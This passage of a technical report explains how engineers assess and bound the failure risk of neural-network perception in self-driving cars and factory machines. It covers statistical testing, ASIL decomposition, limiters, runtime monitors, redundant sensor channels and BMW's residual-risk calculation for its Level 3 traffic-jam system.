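The method cuts the required driving by a factor of four here, but only because the assessors were already fairly sure. At θ = 0.95 the formula requires no driving at all, so the result rests on their belief alone. No amount of failure-free driving will support a limit stricter than ε. The assessors therefore need a good justification for their belief, which is hard to find for a network. Zhao, Salako and colleagues have in mind cars with simple safety channels that don't use machine learning and can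 be verified in the usual way. Without such a channel, assessors have to rely on experience with similar networks and on expert judgement.

Failures during the test increase the mileage required. A car 20 per cent safer than human drivers would be expected to have about 43 fatal accidents over 5 billion miles. If the car has 43 fatal accidents, the method requires 79 billion miles to support the claim that it is 20 per cent safer, while the RAND study's classical approach requires 5 billion.

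The miles must also be at least roughly independent of one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to tests in which one failure makes the next more or less likely. Salako and Muhammad show, for a network that classifies driving situations, that if the assessors have even a little doubt about independence, their guaranteed confidence rises at first as failure-free results come in and then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long run without failures can also mean that conditions were easy the whole time. The decline begins later when the assessors believe the tests to be more independent.

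### New surroundings and new versions

Test results describe one version of the software in one set of conditions. Pai notes that the miss rate stays constant only as long as the mix of inputs does. That mix can change when people start wearing thick winter coats a few months after a summer test, or when a factory repaints its floor.

Updates are harder to deal with because developers make them deliberately and often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test evidence must come from the software version the claim is about, and that every new version of a self-driving car needs some road testing. A manufacturer that retrains a network to correct one dangerous miss can therefore lose years of evidence.

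Assessors may still have reason to believe that the new version is at least as good as the old one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate what this belief is worth after 69 million failure-free miles with the old version:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80 per cent, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one, because the assessors were 90 per cent confident that the old version met its strict target but have only the weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same calculation applies to a move from one city to another.

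### What the failure log leaves out

Field records often show that something went wrong but not what it was. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or blocks it. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe movement or by allowing a dangerous one, and some logs record both as failures without distinguishing them.

The missing detail makes no difference until the first failure, after which it can make an enormous difference. In one example, the monitor makes 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one mistake. An analysis that treats all failures alike requires roughly 10¹⁰ more correct decisions before confidence returns to 95 per cent. One that separates the two types of failure requires about 10¹³, a thousand times as many, which would take one car more than 30,000 years at ten decisions a second. The targets are illustrative and do not come from ASIL D.

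Suppose assessors cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes a certain type of mistake. If the monitor they are testing then makes that mistake, the most sceptical interpretation is that it was never a good monitor, and no amount of further testing restores confidence. Assessors can avoid this by giving reasons why even a good monitor must have at least a tiny probability of making each type of mistake.

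Even with a detailed log, analysts may be unable to tell which decisions were mistakes. If the monitor blocks a movement and the car brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Analysts have to simulate it, and Salako and Muhammad do not model the uncertainty this adds. They also do not convert their failure probability per decision into a rate per mile or per hour.

### Testing around each image

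Testers can also get more information from each test image. A network is robust if small changes to an image, such as in brightness, do not change its answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues combine robustness with the operational profile. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, each with one correct answer, and test the network on random inputs from each cell. They then weight each cell's failure rate by how often its inputs occur in use, and add the results. This is the same sum as for good and dim light, but with thousands of situations instead of two.

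| Task | Cells tested | Ordinary test error | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 62,500 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 170,000 | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Small photographs | 23,000 | 8.5% | 23% |

For the photographs, the estimate is nearly three times the ordinary test error, because the network got many slightly altered images wrong. A developer who looked only at the test error would have been too optimistic about the failure rate.

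The method depends on six assumptions:

- The estimates for different cells are independent.
- Inputs with different correct answers are always some minimum distance apart, and developers can estimate that distance from their data.
- The data are a random sample from real use.
- Every input in a cell has the same correct answer.
- In cells without data, the network does better than random guessing.
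- Inputs are evenly spread within each cell.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues discuss how developers might relax several of these assumptions, but doubt that an equally rigorous method could work with weaker ones. The fifth assumption is awkward for safety because the method treats the network's own majority answer as correct in an empty cell. If the network is consistently wrong about people on crutches and the data include no such people, the method counts its wrong answers as right.

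The other obstacle is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. A point on a square has two values, but a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. The researchers therefore compressed the images into 8 or 16 values and tested only the most common cells. This leaves out rare situations first, and those are likely to include many dangerous misses. Even with these reductions, the photograph task took nearly 7 seconds per cell, or about 43 hours in total, and the researchers gave no confidence limit for the image results.

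### Which levels testing can reach

The lowest failure rate in these trials was one in 200, on the toy problem with points. To match its hardware, the factory machine's camera could miss no more than one person in 74 million. To show that it meets this rate, testers would have to watch 220 million people pass without a miss, which would take more than 900 years with one machine.

Testing can demonstrate looser targets. Werling and colleagues consider field tests able to demonstrate a rate of one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours when a driver is ready to correct it, and 3,000 failure-free hours would be enough. Pai's target for the taxiing aircraft needs about 15,000 failure-free approaches, provided that the signs and conditions vary as they do in use. A maker with 100 test machines could cover the hours for PL a or PL b within a year. PL c takes a few years, during which the maker cannot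 change the network. For PL d and above, and for the ASIL B to D limits, it is impractical to demonstrate the required rate by testing the finished component before release.

Products already in service accumulate operating hours much faster. Ten thousand machines that together run 40 million hours a year would reach the hours needed for PL d in a month and for PL e in nine months. A million cars that each drive 500 hours a year would reach the 300 million hours for ASIL D in about seven months. But this tests the product on the public, and the count is right only if somebody notices every miss. Most misses cause no accident because the person steps aside or the driver brakes, so the maker needs a second sensor or a human observer to find them.

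Makers can also reduce the data they need by testing redundant sensors separately. In one of BMW's examples, this cuts the data by a factor of about 100 if the sensors fail independently.

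## Surrounding a learned component with limits, monitors and redundancy

Because testing cannot show that a network meets a demanding level, engineers usually try to design the system so the network does not need one. They put simple conventional parts around it and give the high ASIL or PL to those parts. For example, a program that caps the steering force may have only a few dozen lines, and developers can specify, review and test it in the usual way. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) lists an added monitor among the most popular safety measures. If the monitor is sufficiently independent of the network, it takes on the ASIL that the network would have had, and the network becomes QM.

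### Decomposition

ISO 26262 has rules for decomposition, which means splitting one requirement between two parts. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives three reasons to use it: a part may be too complex for the rules of a high integrity level, meeting those rules may cost too much, or the part's developers may not have followed ISO 26262. The first reason applies to any trained network, and often all three do.

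These are the permitted splits. No Magic, a maker of modelling software, includes those for ASIL D and C in its documentation.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D) or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C) or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B) or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the original level. Engineers keep it in the notation because some work, such as integrating the two parts, stays at that level, and the hardware targets do not change. The splits are easy to remember if QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, because the two parts then always add up to the original, though this sum is only a convention.

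According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, decomposition requires that each part be able to satisfy the original requirement by itself and that the parts be sufficiently independent. Engineers therefore look for common-cause failures, such as the loss of a shared power supply, and for cascading failures, in which a fault in one part makes the other fail. If the parts are not sufficiently independent, both inherit the original ASIL, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains.

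It is hard for networks to meet the first condition. In one of BMW's examples, the car has three sensor channels, each with its own network, and an error in one channel does not affect how the car reacts. All three channels still keep the original ASIL B. Werling and colleagues point out that no channel detects every obstacle, so none of them satisfies the requirement alone, and ISO 26262 does not allow them a lower level. Morikawa and Matsubara also expect that redundant networks may each have to keep the original level.

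The most useful split for a network is therefore D(D) + QM(D), in which a conventional part does the whole safety job and the network provides comfort or efficiency. This split is possible only if a conventional part can do the whole safety job.

### Limiting the output

A limiter sits between the network and the steering, brakes or motor. It passes on a command unchanged if the command is within fixed limits, and otherwise reduces it to the nearest permitted value.

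Werling and colleagues use lane keeping as their example. If the system suddenly steers hard, even a driver with both hands firmly on the wheel cannot hold the car in its lane, so preventing this carries ASIL D. A limiter can prevent it by capping the steering force, without a camera or a network. If the cap keeps sideways acceleration to 1 m/s², the car takes 1.4 seconds to drift one metre, and the drivers in Ellims and Monkhouse's tests generally began to correct their steering within half a second. Drivers can therefore handle most of the remaining errors, which makes controllability C1 and usually leaves the perception part at QM.

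The engineers split one hazard, leaving the lane, into a violent version and a gentle one, and rated each separately. This is not strictly decomposition, because the limiter and the network have different requirements.

The division depends on the driver to correct errors that stay within the limits, such as a gentle drift into oncoming traffic. The limiter cannot catch this drift because it has no information about where the lane is. Without a driver to correct it, the same drift could be rated S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. Werling and colleagues conclude that the approach fails from Level 3 up, where every component that detects a dangerous situation or reacts to it must meet strict safety requirements.

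In the car that brakes for pedestrians, a limiter that caps automatic braking at 4 m/s² gives the driver behind more time to react to a needless stop. But the cap also applies when there is a pedestrian, and the car then needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 12 metres at 8 m/s². The limiter doesn't help if the network misses the pedestrian, because the network then sends no braking command.

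A limit can protect people the network fails to detect only if it applies all the time. A factory machine whose gearing restricts it to 0.2 metres per second gives those people time to step aside, but it takes six times as long to cross the hall as a machine that drives at 1.2 metres per second.

### Monitoring the network

A monitor checks the network's inputs, outputs or both, and triggers a safe reaction when something looks wrong. Some monitors calculate how much an image differs from the training images and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. This can work well for fog if the training images contained none, but it works less well for a worker in grey overalls on a grey floor, because the image as a whole may still resemble the training images.

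Other monitors check rules. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, wrote a rule in a formal language and generated the monitor's code from it. The rule covers any object that the network classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. The network's confidence in that classification must be above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of the frames. They call the method FAME and tested it with a widely used object detector in CARLA, a driving simulator:

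| Simulated runs | Runs in which the detector failed | Failures the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 challenging runs (rain, glare, fog, partly hidden people) | 31 | 29 | not reported |
| 100 ordinary runs | not itemised | not itemised | 0 |

In one challenging run, the car turned into low sun and the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor caught the error because the detector had found the pedestrian before the turn, and the tracked pedestrian then disappeared without leaving the area.

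In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, and the monitor's rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and suggest another rule, that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it stores the true identity of every object, but a car on the road cannot, because it has only its sensors. A monitor that checks only the detector's output also cannot react to a person the detector never found.

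The monitor itself missed 2 of 31 cases, or 6.5 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 21 per cent. The monitor raised no false alarms, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be up to 3.6 per cent, which would mean a needless reaction in one of every 28 ordinary runs.

Suppose the factory machine's network misses one person in 10,000 and a monitor catches 93.5 per cent of those misses. The machine then overlooks about one person in 150,000. This is a large improvement, but to match its hardware the machine would have to overlook no more than one person in 74 million.

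Yang and Wang suggest that a network responsible for an ASIL D function could be paired with a monitor that meets, for example, ASIL B. The decomposition rules allow this only if the network also meets ASIL B. If the network is rated QM, the monitor must meet ASIL D. Their monitor might well reach ASIL D because it is a small program generated from a precise rule, and it used less than 0.1 per cent of the detector's computing time. But even if its code is correct, the monitor does not help in situations that the rule omits.

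### Redundant channels

Engineers can also run several channels in parallel, each with its own sensor, network or both, and compare the results. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262, as Salay and Czarnecki reproduce it, highly recommends independent parallel redundancy for handling software errors at ASIL D. Each path may use different software.

In BMW's example, the three channels use radar, lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) and a camera, and the car makes an emergency stop if two of them request it. Developers train the three networks on separately collected data so they are less likely to fail together. A fourth channel does the normal, comfortable driving. It is not safety-critical, because the other three intervene when it does not react strongly enough.

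Many designs combine all the sensors into a single picture of the surroundings. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that the sensors in these designs overlap but are not independent. Mud on the camera lens or a metal plate that disrupts the radar can spoil the combined picture. The paper recommends separate channels, such as one with cameras and another with radar and lidar, each of which can drive the car safely if the other is unavailable.

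In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose partial redundancy for transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. Each sensor has its own encoder, a network that turns the sensor's data into a list of numbers, and a shared network combines the lists. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder still supplies usable data. Kirchner and colleagues compare this with redundant subsystems under ASIL decomposition, but they present only a concept, without measurements, and leave the proof of independence to future work. That proof will be difficult because an error in the shared network affects the data from every sensor.

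The lidar data in this design also depend on calibration, because the system projects them onto the camera's image. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a calibration fault can shift the positions of objects while every sensor still appears healthy. Software faults, such as frozen or delayed frames, can also corrupt the data before the system combines them. Different sensors protect better against conditions that affect only one of them, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar, but they may still share a weakness. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes struggle to distinguish stationary objects from the background.

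### How often networks fail together

Suppose two networks each miss one person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same person once in a million encounters. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for the general case:

p(both miss) ≈ ρ × p + p²

Here p is the miss rate of each network and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both networks always miss the same people.

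| Correlation ρ | Both networks miss the same person |
|---|---|
| 0 | once in 1,000,000 encounters |
| 0.01 | once in 91,000 |
| 0.25 | once in 4,000 |
| 0.6 | once in 1,700 |

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation for pairs of small networks. With the same training images, it was 0.71 for handwritten letters and about 0.74 for small photographs. With separate training images, it fell to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or starting weights had almost no effect, so BMW's separate training data are probably more useful than a second network design would be. In another experiment, five networks were given images of the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, as a rough substitute for different sensors, and the average correlation was about 0.25.

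They also tried to train networks to make different mistakes. A mild penalty for shared mistakes raised the accuracy of a pair by almost one percentage point. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut the networks' average accuracy from 91 to 72 per cent.

These were simple tasks, and the networks in the pairs were wrong on 9 to 34 per cent of the images, so the correlations may be different for a detector that misses one person in 1,000. But they would have to be far lower for redundancy to be as effective as it would be if the networks' errors were independent. The correlation was also close to 1 for the images the networks were most certain about. Networks make few mistakes on such images, but when one is wrong the other usually is too, so comparing their outputs may not reveal the error.

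A maker that relies on two channels failing independently also has to show that they do. For a target of one joint miss in a million, the correlation between the channels' misses must be no higher than about 0.001. Showing this with Gottschalk and colleagues' method takes about 2.7 million joint tests, nearly as many as the 3 million needed to test the pair directly. Testing the channels separately therefore saves data only if there is another good reason to believe that they fail independently. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) requires an analysis that either rules out shared failure modes or includes them in the statistical model.

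Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured shared errors in full object detectors, using 2,000 simulated street images from each of five cameras. For each image, they calculated the proportion of objects that every detector got wrong, counting both missed objects and false detections.

| Configuration | Share that all get wrong |
|---|---|
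| One detector | 19.4% |
| Two detectors from the same family | 14.5% |
| Two detectors of different designs | 7.1% |
| Five detectors of different designs | 4.4% |
| One detector with five cameras, 30 cm apart | 9.7% |

Different designs clearly help here, unlike in Gottschalk and colleagues' small networks. But if five detectors, each as good as the first, made errors independently, they would share only about 0.03 per cent of errors, less than a hundredth of the measured share. The figures also make redundancy look slightly better than it is, because each extra detector adds its own false detections, which increase the total number of objects without adding shared errors.

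The result also depends on how the detectors vote. If one detection is enough to stop the car, the system misses fewer people but makes more needless stops. Requiring all the detectors to agree has the opposite effect. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, five detectors that all had to agree scored 0.41, compared with 0.52 for the first detector alone. Four detectors scored 0.61 when at least half had to agree, hardly better than the best one alone at 0.59.

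### Monitors that are themselves trained

If a monitor has to judge camera images, the easiest way to build it is often to train another network. This mostly moves the problem to the monitor, which carries the high ASIL under decomposition and so needs the evidence that was missing for the first network. If the monitor also has to find people, it is just a second channel and will probably miss the same people as the first.

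A trained monitor is more useful if its task is easier. Detecting a dirty lens is a much clearer task than detecting a person in the image, and testers can dirty a lens in as many ways as they like. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 varied trials without a miss would support a miss rate of at most one in 10,000, which is still far from what a high ASIL or PL implies.

Makers can also add a trained monitor without relying on it in the safety argument. It may prevent some accidents, and if it misses a hazard, the system is no less safe than it would be without the monitor. False alarms still matter because a needless stop in a car can be rated ASIL C, so the monitor's braking commands have to go through a conventional limiter too.

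### Conventional protection on machines

On a machine, a conventional part can often perform the whole safety function. The factory machine could carry a safety laser scanner, which measures the distance to nearby objects by timing reflected light. The scanner stops the machine for anything in a defined zone, so it need not distinguish a person from a pallet. The scanner, the safety controller and the contactors make up the safety function and determine its PL. The network can plan routes, or slow the machine early when it detects someone far away, so that the scanner rarely has to stop it. If the network misses someone, the scanner still stops the machine, which loses some time.

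This works only if the network cannot influence the scanner. Because the machine also stops for every pallet in the zone, a builder might want to let the network shrink the zone when it detects nobody nearby. The network would then be part of the safety function again, and the required PL would apply to it.

*ANNIE* (2025) describes two similar protections for robot arms from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work with people. One stops the robot when a person enters the shared space. The other uses sensors to measure the distance to the person and slows the robot as the person gets closer. Neither requires the network that plans the robot's work to be reliable.

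*Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a simulation package for training robots, includes a more flexible safeguard. A learned program chooses an action roughly every 200 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 32 centimetres in that time, so a single check per action would have to be very cautious. A conventional program checks more often. It calculates all the positions that the robot and the person could reach, and if a planned movement fails the check, the robot follows the last movement that passed. The safe state is a complete stop. This is too strict for tasks that require contact, such as handing over a tool, so the package also offers a mode that limits force and power. The calculation depends on the person's position, so on a real robot the safety requirement also covers the sensor that supplies it.

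Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a test of this general kind of protection, which the research institute carried out for the Japanese company Hitachi in 2024 and 2025. A simulated robot arm had to move a workpiece without hitting a worker who entered its space in various ways. A program had learned the arm's movements by trial and error, but this training did not guarantee safety. The institute surrounded the program with an "AI Safety Envelope", a set of measures for self-protection, self-monitoring and self-checking.

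In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure made the arm safer, and combining all of them worked better than using any one alone. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the learned program would have completed safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable. The institute's summary supports the general design but includes no accident rates or PL, so it doesn't show how much risk the envelope removes.

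*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) applies ISO 13849-1 to a robot with two processors of the same type. Duplicating the processor protects people if one breaks, but not if both run the same network and that network fails to detect someone.

### When stopping is not safe

A monitor is useful only if the system has a safe way to react. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* observes that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes a car is safe once a faulty function is switched off. That assumption is reasonable for lane keeping with a driver, who can take over the steering, but an automated vehicle has to keep steering and braking even after a fault.

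Yang and Wang list three possible reactions to an alarm. The car can make a controlled emergency stop, switch to a backup system, or continue more slowly and at a greater distance from other vehicles. Each of these can fail. To stop on the hard shoulder, the car first has to find it, possibly with the camera that caused the alarm. A backup therefore needs its own sensors, and if it also uses a network to interpret them, it may still make the same errors as the main system.

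The cause of an alarm can also make the response less effective. Werling and colleagues describe a car that detects a failure in its steering control and brakes to a stop. If a slippery road caused the failure, it also lengthens the stop. From 60 km/h, a car stops in about 17 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road, but in about 70 metres if it brakes at 2 m/s² on ice. The car may therefore hit something even if the monitor works perfectly. An engineer who multiplies the probabilities of steering failure and braking failure, as if they were independent, will underestimate the risk.

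## Calculating the remaining risk of a whole system: BMW's Level 3 car

Engineers can avoid this mistake by modelling how failures depend on each other and then calculating how often the whole car would injure somebody. Werling and colleagues describe such a method in their March 2025 paper. BMW used the method for the Personal Pilot L3, its eyes-off system for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling works at BMW, and the three co-authors work at exida, the engineering firm Eracons and the Technical University of Munich, so this is largely the maker's own account. They warn that the examples they use to illustrate the method sacrifice some realism for clarity, especially in the numbers, so readers can't use these examples to judge how safe the car is.

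BMW Group's press release *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* announced the system as a 6,000-euro option for Germany only. The system uses cameras, radar, lidar, ultrasonic sensors and a detailed map. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW dropped the option from the car's 2026 facelift, citing limited customer benefit and weak demand. Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that development continues.

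### How much risk is acceptable

BMW's criterion is a positive risk balance, which means that switching the system on must reduce the average risk of injury. For each level of severity, the requirement is

k × λ(system) < λ(human)

Here λ is the number of injury events per hour and k is a safety factor greater than 1. Crashes that other road users cause do not count against the system if it cannot prevent them. In the paper's example, a billion hours of human driving under comparable conditions lead to 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths. The human rate is therefore 10⁻⁸ per hour for deaths, and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for severe injuries and deaths together.

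ISO 21448 also lists other principles, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* summarises. A maker can reduce risk as far as reasonably possible, match the safety of comparable existing systems, or keep the added risk small compared with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. Werling and colleagues calculate the limit under the last principle as 10⁻⁵ deaths per year, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for a car that drives 400 hours a year. This is 2.5 times the human rate in their traffic-jam example, so a system could meet the limit and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

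A positive risk balance also depends on which human driving the maker uses as the baseline. Motorway traffic jams kill few people, so comparing a traffic-jam system with driving on all roads would make the target too easy. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the UN and EU rules for automated vehicles both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU rules tie it to the system's operating conditions. According to the review, it is also unclear how makers should deal with concerns that net accident statistics leave out. For example, a system could reduce total deaths by saving many car occupants while killing a few more roadside workers.

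*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) therefore distinguishes global criteria, which apply to the whole operation, from criteria for individual scenarios. BMW's engineers start from a global limit and give each hazardous scenario a share of it. They can later move part of one scenario's share to another.

### A partly blocked lane

In the main example, the car follows another vehicle in a traffic jam. The vehicle ahead steers around a third one that has stopped between two lanes, and BMW's car suddenly has an obstacle partly in its path. The risk from this scenario is

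λ(injury) = λ(scenario) × p(no adequate reaction) × p(collision) × p(injury)

In the fleet data, such an encounter occurs once every 50 hours, or 2 × 10⁻² times per hour. A car that does not react always hits the obstacle, so the collision probability is 1. The example assumes that one collision in ten is fatal, which makes the injury probability 0.1. A system that never reacted would cause 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour, or one every 500 hours.

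The engineers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate for all scenarios together. The allowed failure probability is therefore

10⁻⁹ / (2 × 10⁻² × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The car may fail to react adequately in one encounter out of two million.

Not every scenario leads to such a requirement. The paper estimates that a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the car never reacts and one crash in ten causes severe injuries, the risk of severe injury is only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which the engineers accept. In another example, automatic lane changes would need a failure rate that seems unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so the engineers remove the function.

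Under ISO 26262, the blocked lane is rated only ASIL B, based on severity S3, exposure E2 and controllability C3. But one failure in two million encounters, with one encounter every 50 hours, is a rate of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which equals the hardware limit for ASIL D.

The results differ because the ASIL table has no entry for the risk budget and sets no limit on missed obstacles. A car could meet every ASIL B requirement and still miss one blocked lane in a thousand.

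### Two votes out of three

According to Werling and colleagues, demonstrating a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter by testing the complete car would take about two million encounters without a failure. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 100 million hours of driving. BMW's engineers instead test the three sensor channels separately and calculate how often at least two of them miss the obstacle, which makes the two-out-of-three vote fail.

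The paper introduces the calculation with pedestrians. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. Dividing misses by encounters would make the first sensor perfect, so the engineers use a Bayesian estimate that treats all miss rates as equally likely before the test:

p = (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that the vote fails is

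p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss to reach the same estimate, so separate tests reduce the data needed by a factor of about 100. These estimates are averages and are less strict than the 3/n bound. After 1,000 encounters without a miss, the Bayesian formula gives a rate of about one in 1,000, while the bound gives three in 1,000.

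The paper later uses the same counts for 1,000 test-track runs of the blocked lane. The resulting estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is 22 times the allowed failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If none of the channels missed the obstacle, about 2,450 runs would bring the estimate down to the allowed level, and that many runs is feasible on a test track.

All of this depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose, as an addition to BMW's example, that in one encounter out of 10,000 a single cause defeats two sensors at once, as when spray from a lorry blinds both the camera and the lidar. The vote then fails even if the radar works.

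| Assumption | Probability that the vote fails | Multiple of the allowed 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors fail independently | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 22 |
| The same sensors, plus the shared cause | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 220 |
| Otherwise perfect sensors, plus the shared cause | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 |

The shared cause accounts for 90 per cent of the failures in the second row, so better sensors would hardly help. The tests would probably miss it, because there is a 90 per cent chance that it never occurs in 1,000 encounters. Ruling out such causes by testing alone would again take millions of encounters, so the hundredfold saving depends on an engineering argument for independence.

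### Finding what influences the sensors

For each scenario, Werling and colleagues look for conditions that affect the sensors rather than simply assuming independence. They start with a list from specialists and then test the listed factors on a track, a step called factor screening.

In one example, the team tests whether the distance at which a sensor detects the obstacle depends on rain, the car's speed, or the obstacle's sideways position or angle. The team first changes one factor at a time, with 20 runs for each of five combinations. Position and speed affect the distance, but the angle does not seem to. The team then tests all 16 combinations of high and low values, with six runs each. These 96 runs show that the angle matters too, and they narrow the margins of error by about a third.

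The example uses artificial data from a known formula, which shows why the first design failed. The angle has no effect at low speed and a large effect at high speed, but the team had changed the angle only at low speed. A test programme can therefore miss an important weakness even with many runs.

The team records the raw sensor data and can feed them into each new version of the software, so retraining a network does not require repeating the runs. Changing a sensor still requires new recordings. The team keeps factors that weakly affect several sensors in the analysis, because they can make the sensors fail together.

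### From dependencies to a risk figure

Next, the engineers draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain quantity to the quantities it influences. It is not a neural network. Rain, for example, has one arrow to detection distance and another to road friction, so the model accounts for cases where the car detects an obstacle late and also brakes badly. Each arrow needs data, but different arrows can use different data sets.

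The engineers then fit a statistical model to each part. Fleet data show how fast the car usually drives in this scenario and how far the obstacle intrudes. Of the obstacles, 72 per cent are cars and 28 per cent are trucks. The engineers use the test-track runs to estimate the probability that a channel misses the obstacle completely. For runs where the channel detects it, they model the detection distance, because seeing an obstacle late is less dangerous than not seeing it. A car at 60 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres before the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 30 km/h.

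In the paper's example, the known factors explain 48 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of detection distance, and the model treats the rest as random noise. If the noise in two sensors has a common source, the engineers have to model that too. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies are hard to estimate for complete failures because these are rare.

A stochastic simulation combines the parts. The computer draws a random encounter, with a speed, an obstacle and a detection distance for each channel. It finds when the second channel requests braking, calculates the impact speed and looks up the probability of injury for a crash of that kind. It repeats this 100,000 times and averages the results.

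For the blocked lane, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, plus or minus 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. With one encounter every 50 hours, this is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios together. The margin of error reflects only the limited number of simulated encounters, not the possibility that the engineers overlooked a shared cause.

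Complete misses account for little of this risk. The vote fails in about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters, so even if every such failure caused a severe injury, roughly four-fifths of the risk would come from encounters where the car braked too late. A calculation that counted only detections and misses would have left out most of the risk.

Sensitivity analysis shows that the car's speed contributes most to the result and that more accurate brake control would hardly help. The engineers could make the sensors react sooner by filtering their signals less, but this would cause more false braking. Lowering the maximum speed in general would make the system much less useful. However, fleet data show that drivers stop between lanes when the neighbouring lane is congested. The engineers therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, and choose a limit that keeps the risk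 within the budget. This requires no change to the networks.

After analysing each scenario, the engineers add up the risks. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the same kind of sum, in which each scenario's risk is the product of exposure, crash probability and severity. The sum includes only scenarios that somebody has identified, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list.

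### Monitoring after release

Field monitoring is meant to catch overlooked scenarios and changes in traffic. For example, the paper describes a team that analyses every emergency stop in the customer fleet around the clock. If stops cluster on a stretch of road, BMW can switch the system off there. Werling and colleagues report that the system is operating within the expected norms, but they publish no figures.

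Monitoring can check the model's inputs, such as how often lanes are blocked, much sooner than it can check the predicted number of deaths. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each used the system for 100 hours a year would need 300 years without a death to show, by the 3/n bound, that the death rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

### The case against the standards

Besides objecting that ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error, Werling and colleagues criticise it for leaving the acceptable risk implicit, so a maker cannot substitute a positive risk balance. The ASIL table also treats each hazard the same way however many there are, although people in the car face their combined risk. And the ASIL generally rises with hours of use, whereas a comparison with human drivers does not depend on them. Werling and colleagues would like a revised standard to link each ASIL to a failure rate, as IEC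 61508 does for SILs, and to state the acceptable risk separately.

The argument about the number of hazards is hard to dispute. The argument about hours of use is weaker, because someone who uses a system for twice as many hours a year is exposed to twice the risk, which is a reasonable ground for stricter development. A fixed table also has an advantage over a criterion that the maker calculates from accident statistics and a safety factor of its own choosing, because engineers may disagree about the ratings but cannot change the table.

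The paper also calls for numerical analysis, instead of the current decomposition rule, to decide when redundant channels may have a lower ASIL. This analysis would depend on the probability of shared failures, which is the hardest figure to obtain, so the cautious current rule has some merit.

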